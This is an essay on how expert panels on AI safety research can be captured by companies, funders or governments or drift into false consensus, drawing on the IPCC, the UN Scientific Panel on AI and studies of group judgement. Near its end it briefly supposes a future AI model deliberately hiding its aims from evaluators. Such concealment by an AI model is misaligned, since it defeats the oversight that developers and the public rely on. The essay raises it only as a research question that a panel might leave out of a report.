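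A panel would do better to accept a developer's test result on the condition that the developer lists all the relevant tests it ran, shows the panel the underlying records, and lets an outsider repeat some of the tests. OpenAI allowed something close to the second of these after the Hugging Face break-in, when one researcher from Redwood and two from METR worked on its premises for six days. If a developer refuses, the panel can still report the figure as the company's own but should not let a ranking depend on it.

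The panel should also state what each test measures. Testing whether a model can help make a weapon with its safeguards off measures something like hazard, while testing it with the safeguards on is closer to measuring risk. A model could give dangerous help in the first test but not in the second, so two honest panels could publish conclusions that seem as contradictory as those on glyphosate.

### What news reports show about capture

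*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to catalogue industry influence on AI policy. It lists 27 mechanisms of capture, such as lobbying, funding research and hiring former officials, and finds 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most frequent categories were influence on public debate and knowledge, which includes playing down risks, and "elusion of law", which means ignoring or stretching laws on matters such as privacy and copyright. The most common argument in industry's favour, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 of the articles.

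These figures do not measure how much capture there is. The researchers took 25 articles from a collection of relevant stories that they and other experts had compiled. The other 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of the EU AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the first group and only 3 percent of the second, so the results depended heavily on the choice of articles. News stories also tend to cover lawsuits and public disputes, while reporters would rarely hear about a private conversation over a panel's membership.

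The coding also required a lot of judgement. Two people read each article separately, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled differences by discussion and dropped labels they could not agree on, which is reasonable, but another team might well have reached a different total. Birhane and colleagues write that they did not set out to quantify the extent of capture, and that their results do not show whether these mechanisms changed any regulation. The list of mechanisms is more useful to a panel than the count, because organisers could use it to check for routes of influence that a financial disclosure form would not cover, such as a developer sponsoring the event where the panel meets.

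### Should company researchers be members?

One reason to include company researchers on expert panels is that they see systems months before the public does. They may know that a promising method stopped working on the newest model, which could save a funder from spending millions on it. The experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) valued industry's talented researchers and its data on how people use AI, though several doubted that company research was neutral. One thought AI safety researchers were prejudiced against traditional academia, so a panel of only professors might struggle to win the field's respect.

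Inside knowledge is a problem if nobody else can check it. Suppose a company researcher says, "We tried that and it failed," but cannot reveal the data. The body's other members have to either accept the claim or ignore it, and if they accept it, one person can get a rival research agenda rejected without showing any evidence. The researcher may believe the claim and still have left out that the company tried the method for only two weeks.

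*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggests a way to get the information without giving companies control. The proposal, written for an Oxford University research group while governments were negotiating the panel's design, would have a central committee of 15 to 20 experts draft the main report. Nobody who currently worked for industry or government, or earned significant consulting fees from either, could join the committee. A separate industry advisory council, including large developers, smaller firms and companies that use AI, would meet the committee at least three times a year and comment on drafts. The council could also add a footnote to the report if its members were unanimous.

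Four working groups of 15 to 20 specialists would write more detailed reports. Each could include up to three experts with ties to industry, because the groups would need current information. In the body of the proposal, the cap of three also covers people with ties to campaign groups and other civil society organisations. Company researchers would therefore make up at most a fifth of a working group, so they could explain what they know but could not win a vote alone.

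This is a sensible compromise, but its definition of a tie is too narrow for AI safety. It explicitly allows former employees and does not mention shares, so someone who left a developer last month with millions of dollars in stock could apparently join the central committee. Yet it would exclude current staff of the UK AI Security Institute, who are among the few people who can test unreleased models without working for a developer. The proposal would nevertheless make the institute vice-chair of the working group on risks. The definition also does not cover intellectual commitment, which would matter more for a ranking than for the evidence reviews that Morse and colleagues had in mind.

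The UN chose a single panel instead, so the cap of three has not been tested there, and we can only guess the right number for a panel that ranks research. In a working group of 15, three company researchers would decide the result if the other 12 members split six to six between two agendas.

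## How can funders and governments steer an expert body?

A panel could limit company researchers to a few seats and still depend on an outside body, usually a government or a donor, for its task, money and staff. That government or donor can influence the result without discussing the findings with any member. It can write the question, choose the members, pay for the work, approve the text, set the schedule, or punish the panel for findings it dislikes.

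Funders and governments can also steer an expert body by delaying its reports or punishing it for its findings, though these methods get less attention. Governments can benefit from delaying a report as much as from weakening it. At several meetings in 2024 and 2025, they could not agree on when the IPCC should finish its next set of climate reports, because some did not want the reports ready for a UN review of climate policy in 2028. The possible example of punishment is the US Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress closed in 1995 by ending its budget. The new Republican majority said it was saving money, while some of the office's defenders thought its critical studies of missile defence had lost it support. Such motives are hard to prove, but staff at other advisory bodies could still infer that critical work might put their funding at risk.

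### Governments approve the climate panel's summary

The IPCC's authors write reports of thousands of pages, which governments accept without editing. But government delegates go through the short summary for policymakers line by line and must agree on each sentence by consensus. The authors attend and can refuse a change that contradicts the full report, but they can't insist on keeping a sentence. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) calls this approval process the IPCC's most serious independence problem, ahead of its funding.

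In April 2014 governments met in Berlin to approve a summary on cutting emissions. The economist Robert Stavins, one of the lead authors on international cooperation, wrote afterwards that delegates had removed almost 75 percent of the text on his subject, cutting anything that made even one government uncomfortable. They also removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income. The text and charts stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read.

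In exchange, governments find it harder to disown what they have approved, though some still do. In December 2018, two months after governments approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait stopped the UN climate talks from "welcoming" that report. In January 2026, the United States announced that it would leave the IPCC.

Line-by-line approval would suit a ranking of research even less. Delegates in Berlin cut charts that compared groups of countries, and a ranking consists entirely of comparisons. A government that had just paid for a large interpretability programme would have good reason to object to a sentence that ranked interpretability third.

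The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a milder arrangement for the UN's AI panel, in which an advisory council could amend and approve reports by a two-thirds vote. No single objector could then delete a sentence. Working groups would also publish preliminary drafts, so anyone could see what the final version left out. The UN adopted neither the voting rule nor the public drafts.

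### The Energy Department picks five authors

Governments have less need to edit a report if they choose authors whose views already suit them. In spring 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, recruited five researchers to review how greenhouse gases affect the US climate. All five were known for arguing that mainstream climate science overstates the danger or the certainty. They had about two months to produce a draft, and the Department of Energy published the report in July. Wright wrote in the foreword that he had not controlled their conclusions. That may well be true, but he had little need to control them once he had chosen researchers with those views.

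The Environmental Protection Agency cited the report when it proposed to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, the legal basis for US limits on vehicle emissions. The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, both advocacy groups, sued under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires advisory groups like the one behind the report to hold open meetings and have a fairly balanced membership. The Energy Department dissolved the advisory group in September and argued that this made the case pointless. On 30 January 2026 Judge William Young, of the federal court in Massachusetts, ruled that the department had broken the law.

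By then the report had been public for six months. In February the EPA withdrew the 2009 finding anyway, mainly on legal grounds, and said it was not relying on the five authors' work. The critics won a clear legal judgment, but it came too late to stop the report from influencing debate during the proposal's comment period. Meanwhile, the National Academies had quickly reviewed the same science, and the Republican chair of a House committee had opened an inquiry into that review.

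### The Academies and the Sackler family

Donations can cause trouble for an expert body even if the donor asks for nothing. Members of the Sackler family owned Purdue Pharma, which made the opioid OxyContin. In April 2023 The New York Times reported that Sacklers had given the US National Academies about $19 million since 2000. During those years the Academies advised the government on pain and opioids. Their advice included a 2011 report on pain relief, whose panel also had ties to opioid makers.

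The Academies replied that they had never used Sackler money for advice on opioids and that legal restrictions prevented them from returning it. In early 2024 the National Academy of Sciences asked a court in Washington to let it take the family's name off the funds, which had grown to about $30 million, and spend them on other scientific work.

Nobody has shown that the donations changed a report, but the possibility could not be ruled out when the newspaper published its article, because the Academies had not held a public review of the question. Better disclosure forms for committee members would not have revealed the donations, because the money went to the institution. A reader of the 2011 report could have learned of them only if the Academies had listed their own relevant donors in it.

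### How governments set up the UN panel on AI

Most of these levers apply to the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Governments agreed to create it in September 2024 and spent much of the next year negotiating the terms. They began by narrowing what the panel could study. According to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, negotiators added an explicit limit to non-military AI in the draft of 24 June 2025. So the panel can't assess autonomous weapons, for example, however strong the evidence about them becomes.

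Governments adopted the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) without a vote on 26 August 2025. The text gives the panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer, and none can work for the UN. Every year the panel must produce a summary report that is relevant to policy but makes no policy recommendations.

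Candidates had to disclose all conflicts of interest when nominated, and members have to keep doing so. But governments did not settle who checks the disclosures, whether the public can see them, or what happens to a member who has a conflict. They also did not say how the panel should reach conclusions or handle dissent.

Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explains that governments chose vague terms because they could not agree on detailed ones. At the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, a plenary of all member states sets the rules, including those on conflicts of interest. The developing countries wanted a lighter version for AI, in which governments could offer guidance on administration and governance. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke represented one side, but his account fits the resolution, which leaves these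 matters open.

The UN Secretary-General then held an open call, which drew more than 2,600 applications, and nominated 40 people. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States had asked for the vote and called the panel an "overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", although two of the 40 members are American.

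| Lever | IPCC | Energy Department group | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Governments | Energy secretary | General Assembly sets the limits; panel picks topics |
| Members | Elected scientists choose authors, largely from government nominees | Energy secretary | Secretary-General proposes; General Assembly appoints |
| Money | Mostly governments | The department | UN staff support, three governments and a foundation |
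| Text | Governments approve the summary | The authors | The panel |
| Calendar | Governments | The department | General Assembly |
| Ending it | Governments | Energy secretary | General Assembly |

Governments gave up control of the AI panel's text, the most visible way to steer it. They kept control of its schedule, since the panel has to report in time for an annual UN meeting on AI governance. They can also decide the panel's future at a review during the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027, well before the members' terms end in February 2029.

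### Who sits on the panel, and who pays for it

Four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large US technology companies, as Oweke points out. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists them as Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce. They can't win a vote on their own, but the plan that Morse and colleagues drew up for the UN would have kept all four off the committee that drafts the main report. At least four other members list a current position at a company outside big tech, such as the Spanish firm Multiverse Computing.

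Several members also have ties to governments. Yutaka Matsuo chairs the Japanese government's expert committee on AI strategy, and Qinghua Lu works for Australia's national science agency. Andrei Neznamov, the Russian member, is a managing director at Sberbank, a bank that the Russian state controls. Ukraine said before the vote that an expert nominated by Russia might have a conflict of interest.

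The General Assembly gave the panel no new budget. It asked for UN staff support within existing resources and invited voluntary contributions from governments, foundations and the private sector, so AI companies may donate. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of the philanthropy of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. The panel's secretariat writes that the panel could not have done its work without them. The resolution requires the UN to make contributions public "in the interest of full transparency", but the disclosure in the report is limited because it names the four contributors without giving amounts or conditions.

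Spain had also offered to host the panel's first in-person meeting, held in Madrid in April 2026. Two months later Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, told the General Assembly that more such meetings were vital and asked governments to keep paying for them. The United Nations transcript *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) records his appeal and the governments' own requests. India wanted the panel to give as much attention to AI's benefits for developing countries as to its risks. China hoped for practical recommendations, which the panel isn't allowed to make. The European Union suggested nine subjects for shorter papers.

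Bengio was asking for money from people whose requests he might have to refuse. Nobody at the meeting threatened to withhold the money, and governments are entitled to say what they would find useful.

The panel's staff could also be a route for influence. Oweke writes that governments did not want to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and preferred to draw on several agencies, because UN bodies compete for money and for control of AI policy. That office nevertheless coordinates the secretariat, with help from other agencies. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and nobody at the UN reviews or approves the findings. The staff who helped with drafting answered to the panel on substance, but nine other UN officials served as rapporteurs, several of them from agencies with their own AI programmes,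 such as UNESCO.

### What the critics found missing

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. A week later Tucker and colleagues, who work on AI policy at Umeå University in Sweden, argued that the report did not establish the panel's independence. They said they had no evidence of capture, but objected that readers could not check for it.

Critics pointed out that the panel had published neither its members' declarations of interest nor its method for choosing and ranking topics. They thought it had focused most on the most advanced AI and catastrophic risk, at the expense of the harm that existing systems already do, and they noticed that this emphasis matched the research of some of its best-known members. The panel was supposed to document disagreement as well as consensus, but they found only a smoothed "broad consensus". They also noted that the panel relied heavily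 on evidence from developers and people close to them, even though it had warned that developers often assess the safety of their own systems.

The strongest complaint is about declarations of interest. Tucker and colleagues note that the European Medicines Agency posts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and that even the IPCC, which keeps declarations confidential, has a standing committee to review them.

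The charge about topics is harder to judge. Most of the panel's seven working groups dealt with subjects such as jobs, human rights, child safety and education, so the members did not neglect present harms when they divided up the work. But Bengio told the General Assembly only that they had chosen the themes most pressing for policy, not how they decided which those were. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* goes further and blames Bengio's concern with existential risk for a definition of AI that leaves out the people who build it. That seems overstated, since the panel writes at length about how few companies control the technology.

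As an example of developer evidence, Tucker and colleagues mention the estimate that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubles every few months. This is not their best example, because the panel draws on METR for the estimate, and METR depends on developers for access but not for money.

They propose five changes:

- Publish a method for weighing evidence, choosing priorities and settling disagreements, including what counts as consensus.
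- Publish meeting summaries, the evidence people submit, and the panel's replies to outside experts.
- Set out competing scientific views where members disagree, with fixed wording for degrees of confidence.
- Publish every member's interests and every donor's amounts and conditions, and set up a standing committee with rules on recusal.
- Pool donations so that no government's money pays for a particular report, and separate the scientific work from the secretariat.

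The panel could make the first three changes itself, but the last two also require member states and UN officials to act. The article discloses that Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so she, at least, is unlikely to oppose having one.

Publishing meeting summaries could expose an expert body's members to pressure, a risk that Tucker and colleagues don't discuss. The US National Academies keep their deliberations closed for this reason, and on a UN panel, a public record of who said what could lead a member's own government to pressure them. Summaries that leave out names would avoid most of that risk.

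### The panel's answer

The co-chairs had answered some of these points in June, before the report came out. The EU asked how the panel managed conflicts of interest, given how many members had ties to technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes. Ressa replied that members disclosed their interests continuously, that support staff had limited roles, and that the panel strictly controlled who could attend its meetings or see its documents. She said members discussed any concerns about undue influence openly among themselves. As UN experts, members have also promised not to take instructions from any government or other source.

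These are real safeguards, but they all operate inside the panel. Ressa did not say who reviews the disclosures or whether a member has ever had to step aside. Britain asked whether the panel would publish its methodology, but the co-chairs did not answer that part of the question at the meeting.

Bengio said that each member could read the whole text at the end and either sign off or refuse, and that the report would record any refusal. Nobody refused. No member could veto the majority view, so a government with influence over one member could not have blocked a finding, whereas a single delegation at the IPCC can delay agreement on a sentence.

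The co-chairs were less consistent about what the members had agreed to. At the launch, according to the United Nations transcript, Ressa called the contents "the minimum we all agree on". In June, Bengio had said that reaching consensus sometimes meant writing about points that a sufficient majority agreed on. The report carries a disclaimer that no member has to endorse every point. A government that heard only Ressa would overestimate how firmly the members agreed.

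Both co-chairs defended the decision to make no recommendations. Bengio argued that the panel would quickly become politicised if it gave policy advice, and Ressa said that its restraint made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila. These are good reasons for a panel that reviews evidence to avoid recommendations, but a panel that has to tell governments which research to fund cannot avoid making them.

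### The Byline Times investigation

In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in the British newspaper Byline Times that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it assessed, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The article, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, also reported that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest after the newspaper's findings.

Some ties between the co-chairs and technology donors were already public. Bengio is co-president of LawZero, whose early backers included the Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy. The Omidyar Network, whose fund supports the panel, once invested in Rappler, the news site Ressa co-founded. Omidyar gave its stake to Rappler's managers in 2018.

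None of this shows that a donor influenced a finding. The panel warned of catastrophic outcomes and wrote that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI are lacking, which an investor in AI is unlikely to want to hear. But some of these donors have worried about such outcomes for years, so the emphasis on catastrophic risk might suit them better than it suits the companies. Published declarations would not settle which interpretation is right, but they would give people the facts they need to debate it.

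The panel doesn't appear to have published any conflict-of-interest rules since then. The UN's pages on the panel state the duty to disclose but don't include members' declarations, recusal rules or donation amounts.

### Why independence from companies can conflict with independence from governments

Oweke recalls that governments widely agreed on protecting the panel from big technology companies but argued bitterly about protecting it from governments. They treated these as separate problems, but solving one can make the other worse.

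At the IPCC, member states jointly write and enforce the conflict-of-interest rules. When richer countries kept governments out of the AI panel's procedures, they also removed the only outside body that could have imposed such rules on members with company ties. The panel's 40 members, including four employees of large technology companies, therefore had to write their own rules.

Funding creates a similar problem. A panel that refused donations from companies and from philanthropies funded by technology fortunes would depend almost entirely on governments, which aren't neutral about AI companies. The United States and China are home to most of the leading AI developers, and many other governments want an AI industry of their own. A finance ministry that hopes to attract data centres may dislike a harsh assessment of AI as much as the companies do.

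Governments can also use rules against outside influence to attack their critics. In 2018 the Philippine securities regulator ordered Rappler to close, saying the Omidyar investment broke the country's limits on foreign media ownership. Rappler had been reporting critically on President Rodrigo Duterte. A court overturned the order in 2024. An expert from a country with a similar government could reasonably fear that officials would use a published list of foreign grants in the same way. That danger is a reason to let an independent committee decide what to publish about members who face it, but it doesn't justify keeping a salary from Microsoft secret.

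The two kinds of independence conflict less if governments set the conflict-of-interest rules and commit several years of pooled funding before anyone starts writing, then have no say over the text. The US National Academies have roughly this arrangement with their sponsors. But sponsors can still decline to pay for the next study, and governments have kept similar power over the UN panel. Its next annual report is due in May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report* page, a few months before the session at which the General Assembly can decide whether the panel continues.

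## Why do committees report more agreement than their members hold?

Honest committee members can report a false consensus without any pressure from a company, a donor or a government. Whether they do depends on whom the organisers invited and how the members talk and write.

### How honest members end up agreeing too much

The easiest way to get agreement is to invite people who already agree. The five authors whom the US energy secretary recruited in 2025 are an extreme case. Members of such a panel may report their own views accurately, but readers err when they take the panel's agreement for the whole field's. An organiser can also choose a like-minded panel by accident, because researchers tend to recommend colleagues who work the way they do. Hulme, in *Scientific Consensus-seeking*, cites a 2018 experiment in which 29 teams analysed the same data to find out whether football referees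 give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. A panel that happened to be drawn only from those twenty would have been unanimous, even though the teams as a whole split about two to one.

The order in which people speak also matters. Suppose the members of a panel speak in turn, and each has private evidence that points to the better of two research agendas 65 percent of the time. The first two both name agenda A. The third has evidence for B, but reasons that this makes it two against one, and names A as well. The fourth learns nothing from the third, who would have named A either way, and so faces the same choice. Everyone ends up endorsing A based on two people's evidence, and there is about a 22 percent chance that both of them were wrong. Economists call this an information cascade, and it can happen even when nobody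 is timid. Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt produced cascades in a laboratory experiment, reported in 1997, in which students took turns guessing which of two urns a ball had come from. If the first speaker is also famous, the others have even more reason to follow.

Discussion may not prevent this, even though members can explain their reasons as well as their conclusions, because groups tend to discuss what everybody already knows. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, four neutral ones and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good, eight neutral and four bad. In some groups, every member read everything. In the others, each member read about all four of A's bad points but only two of the good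 ones, a different two for each person. The four members together still had all the information, and the experimenters had warned them that the others might know things they didn't.

When every member had read all the information, 83 percent of the groups chose candidate A, but only 18 percent did when the information was scattered among members. Talking did not correct the members' first impressions. In the version that made B look best, support for B rose from 61 percent before discussion to 75 percent after. Members of the scattered groups came away remembering more of the winner's good points but not significantly more of its bad points, which they could have learned from each other. Even a weak early lead tended to last. In 16 groups, two members initially preferred one candidate while the other two each preferred a different one, and the candidate with two supporters won 13 times.

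Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose each member has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact he or she knows. In a group of four, a fact that everyone knows will come up 76 percent of the time, and a fact that only one member knows will come up 30 percent of the time. In a committee of twelve, the first figure rises to 99 percent and the second stays at 30. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer. The students had no expertise and little at stake, so the effect may be smaller on an expert panel. But if only one member of an alignment panel knows that a method failed on a newer model, that fact may never come up.

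Members who still disagree after talking can choose words that hide their disagreement. In March 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year "should be considered a serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent, who sat on the board that had worked on the text, recalls that a State Department official asked him what odds this meant. Kent had been thinking of 65:35 in favour of an attack, but the official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, whose odds ranged from 20:80 to 80:20. They had all accepted the phrase while disagreeing about whether an attack was more likely than not. An alignment panel could do the same with a sentence such as "interpretability is a promising area".

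If members can't agree on any wording, the committee can leave the point out. Readers then can't tell whether members thought the topic unimportant or argued about it for days. The philosopher John Beatty argues in *Consensus* (2018) that consensus at the IPCC means less that everyone agrees than that nobody openly objects. Members may stay silent because they are tired or because they are saving their objections for something more important. Beatty's earlier *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006) examines a group of scientists who had to decide the maximum acceptable dose of radiation in the 1950s. According to the paper, concerns about credibility and authority affected how they weighed presenting a united position against reporting their differences accurately. Critics of the UN's AI panel suspect that its smooth text also masks disagreement.

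### When is agreement weak evidence?

People trust a consensus partly because so many experts seem unlikely to make the same mistake. The French mathematician Condorcet made this idea precise in 1785. His jury theorem, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), applies to a group voting between two answers, one of which is correct. If the members judge independently and each has the same chance, above one half, of being right, then the chance that the majority is right increases with the size of the group (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

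If 15 independent judges are each right 65 percent of the time, their majority is right about 89 percent of the time. If the same 15 people speak in turn and fall into a cascade like the one above, their majority is right about 78 percent of the time, although the group looks closer to unanimous.

Judgements can also be correlated if nobody copies anybody. A correlation of 0 means that one judge's mistakes tell you nothing about another's, and a correlation of 1 means that the judges are always right or wrong together. A correlated group is worth roughly as much as a smaller independent one, whose size is

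effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between pairs of them. The formula gives the number of independent judges whose average vote would vary by chance as much as the real group's does. For 15 judges with a correlation of 0.3, it gives 15 / (1 + 14 × 0.3), or about 3. A majority of three independent judges is right about 72 percent of the time, only seven points better than one judge alone. Adding members would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which here is 3.3. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, similarly found that the most one can learn from dependent sources tends to be "remarkably low".

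The 72 percent is an approximation. A different approximation, from *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), treats the number of correct votes as following a bell curve and gives about 70 percent. An exact answer requires more information because, as *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) points out, pairwise correlations do not determine how often three voters are all right at once. The correlation of 0.3 is only an example, since nobody appears to have measured the correlation among alignment researchers.

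The correlation between committee members' judgements is probably well above zero. Voters' judgements become correlated when they share evidence, concepts and methods, and a secret ballot doesn't prevent this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Many alignment researchers trained in the same few programmes, read the same papers and test their ideas on the same models. They also depend on a small number of funders, who may have picked them for similar reasons.

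AI models that grade other models' answers show how large the effect can be, because researchers can check thousands of their verdicts. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared the answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models were worth about two independent judges. Their majority was right 72 percent of the time, but would have been right about 94 percent of the time if their errors had been independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong in about one case in 11, compared with about one in 10,000 for independent judges.

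More accurate judges may share more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared three leading models from three companies. Each was right more than 90 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, against about 0.2 for a group of weaker models. A panel with one eminent researcher from each of three laboratories may also be less diverse than it looks, although the numbers will differ for people. A more diverse group can still be less accurate. A mixed group of 11 strong and weak models had a much higher effective number than the three leading ones, but its majority was right slightly less often.

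Condorcet's theorem also implies that adding judges makes a majority less accurate when each judge is more likely to be wrong than right. If misleading evidence reduces each judge's chance of being right to 35 percent, a majority of 15 independent judges will be right only 11 percent of the time. Alignment researchers could face such evidence if a method works well on today's models for a reason that won't apply to later ones.

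Finally, the theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer, and a ranking of research agendas depends partly on values. Twelve experts may agree on a ranking because they have similar values, in which case a funder with different values has little reason to follow it.

### The missing ice in the 2007 sea-level range

The IPCC's 2007 assessment projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. This range excluded rapid changes in ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica, because the IPCC judged that existing models could not estimate them reliably. The previous assessment, in 2001, had given a range of 9 to 88 centimetres. The two ranges are not directly comparable, but a coastal planner who compared them could easily have concluded that the worst case had improved.

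*The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) argues that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus draws attention to the expected outcome, which published figures then fix in policymakers' minds. Now that the basic science was credible, the paper argues, governments had at least as much need to hear about extreme possibilities that a consensus might exclude or play down. The climate scientist James Hansen (2007) warned that "scientific reticence" about ice sheets could "lock in future disasters".

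Scientists who had worked on the assessment replied in *Science* in January 2008. Their letter, *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), accused Oppenheimer and his colleagues of several misleading statements, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk. They had a point, because the summary for policymakers stated that the range excluded rapid changes in ice flow and that the IPCC could not give an upper limit. Inventing a figure without a usable model would have been hard to defend. But people repeat a range of numbers much more often than the caveat attached to it, and the lack of a known upper limit was arguably the more important finding for anyone planning a sea wall.

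In 2013 Keynyn Brysse and colleagues argued that the problem was general. They thought scientists' professional habits of restraint and scepticism lead them to err "on the side of least drama", and so they tend to underestimate climate change. Oppenheimer co-wrote the paper, so it does not independently support his earlier complaint. A comparison summarised by the website Skeptical Science provides some evidence of underestimation. From 1993 to 2011 satellites measured sea level rising by 3.2 millimetres a year, 60 percent faster than the IPCC's best estimate for those years.

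The same comparison found that temperatures had risen about as fast as the IPCC had projected, so the caution was not uniform. The 2007 assessment also erred in the other direction when it claimed that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. And consensus may not have caused the low sea-level estimate, since a scientist working alone with the same poor models of ice might have produced the same number. After the models improved, the IPCC included rapid ice changes in its 2013 range, and its upper figure for sea-level rise by late this century increased to 82 centimetres.

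An alignment panel would probably face a similar temptation. Suppose its members agree on how often today's models misbehave in tests, but their estimates of the chance that a future model will deliberately hide its aims range from 1 percent to 50 percent. If the report omits the second question because members disagree, a funder may conclude that it matters less and move money away from the risk the panel understands least.

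### Should a panel aim for consensus at all?

Beatty and the political theorist Alfred Moore argued in 2010 that expert panels should not aim for consensus, at least in the usual sense. In their view, requiring agreement encourages experts to settle too early in order to protect the group's authority. They held that good deliberation needs people who are genuinely committed to a dissenting view, and a panel that includes them may never agree. They proposed the more modest aim that everyone, including the dissenters, accepts that the deliberation was adequate and that the result can stand as the group's position. Miller, in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, reviews this debate and writes that the proposal's realistic prospects "remain to be seen". Courts already do something similar, since a judge who writes a dissent still accepts the ruling as the court's.

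The philosopher Miriam Solomon has a different objection, based on NIH's medical consensus conferences. She argues that a consensus statement is premature when the evidence on a treatment is insufficient, and that doctors don't need one when the evidence is clear. A conference is useful only when there is enough evidence but its meaning is not yet obvious, and NIH usually missed that moment. She also cites research in which discussion made groups more extreme, and would rather combine judgements that people have formed separately.

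Laszlo Kosolosky and Jeroen Van Bouwel replied that Solomon had judged the conferences by the wrong standard. They distinguish an academic consensus, on a question that scientists ask among themselves, from an "interface" consensus, on a question that arises where science meets policy. For example, a health service needs to decide which patients should get a treatment first, which a laboratory may never need to do. A panel can answer such questions and explain its reasoning, which a statistical average of studies can't do.

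By Solomon's test, any consensus on which alignment agenda will work for much more capable systems is premature, because nobody has the evidence. But a funder still has to decide what to do with next year's budget, even if it decides to wait. How to use that budget is an interface question, so a panel can reasonably answer it as long as it doesn't present the answer as a scientific finding.

Defenders of consensus say that officials can't use conflicting advice. The historian Naomi Oreskes considers speaking with one voice central to how science works. The IPCC's record offers some support. For many years it estimated that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C, and Hulme describes how this range gave the policy debate a common starting point. If each research group had lobbied for its own figure, governments would have had an easy excuse to do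 nothing.

Authority that depends on unanimity is fragile. Hulme points out that many of the IPCC's critics share its defenders' assumption that proper science leads everyone to the same conclusion, so they can treat a single dissenter as proof that the science is unsound. Parliaments and courts act on majority votes without losing their authority, partly because people accept the procedure. The political scientist David Guston has suggested that scientific panels should vote too.

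The defenders are right that a funder needs a clear recommendation, but the members don't all have to agree with it. The imaginary committee in which seven of twelve members put AI control first could recommend it on that basis, report the numbers, and ask the other five only whether the process was fair. The funder would have a clear recommendation and know the decision was close.

### Real disagreement and manufactured doubt

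Publishing dissent is risky because it can help people who want a settled question to look open. By manufacturing doubt, they make a small minority with an interest in the outcome look like one side of a real split among experts. Tobacco companies did this for decades against the evidence that smoking causes cancer, and a 1969 company memo included the line "doubt is our product". *Merchants of Doubt*, a 2010 book by Oreskes and Erik Conway, traces similar tactics in the fight over climate science.

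Besides false consensus, which hides real disagreement, a panel has to guard against manufactured doubt, which exaggerates disagreement that barely exists. The obvious defence against either problem can make the other worse. Printing every objection at equal length helps people trying to manufacture doubt. Requiring unanimity puts pressure on honest dissenters and also lets one stubborn member with a financial interest block the report.

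The philosophers Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner have proposed a test. They consider dissent from a scientific claim harmful if it meets all four of these conditions:

- wrongly rejecting the claim would probably have severe consequences outside science;
- the dissenting research violates established standards;
- the dissenters accept risks to the public in order to avoid risks to producers;
- the public and the producers are largely different people.

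This test works reasonably well for tobacco but would work less well for alignment, where researchers have few established standards to violate. Suppose a developer pays for a study concluding that its models are very unlikely to hide their aims. The study might meet the other three conditions, but experts would disagree about whether its methods were bad or just new. A panel using the test would have to treat most disputes in the field as genuine, which is probably correct for now.

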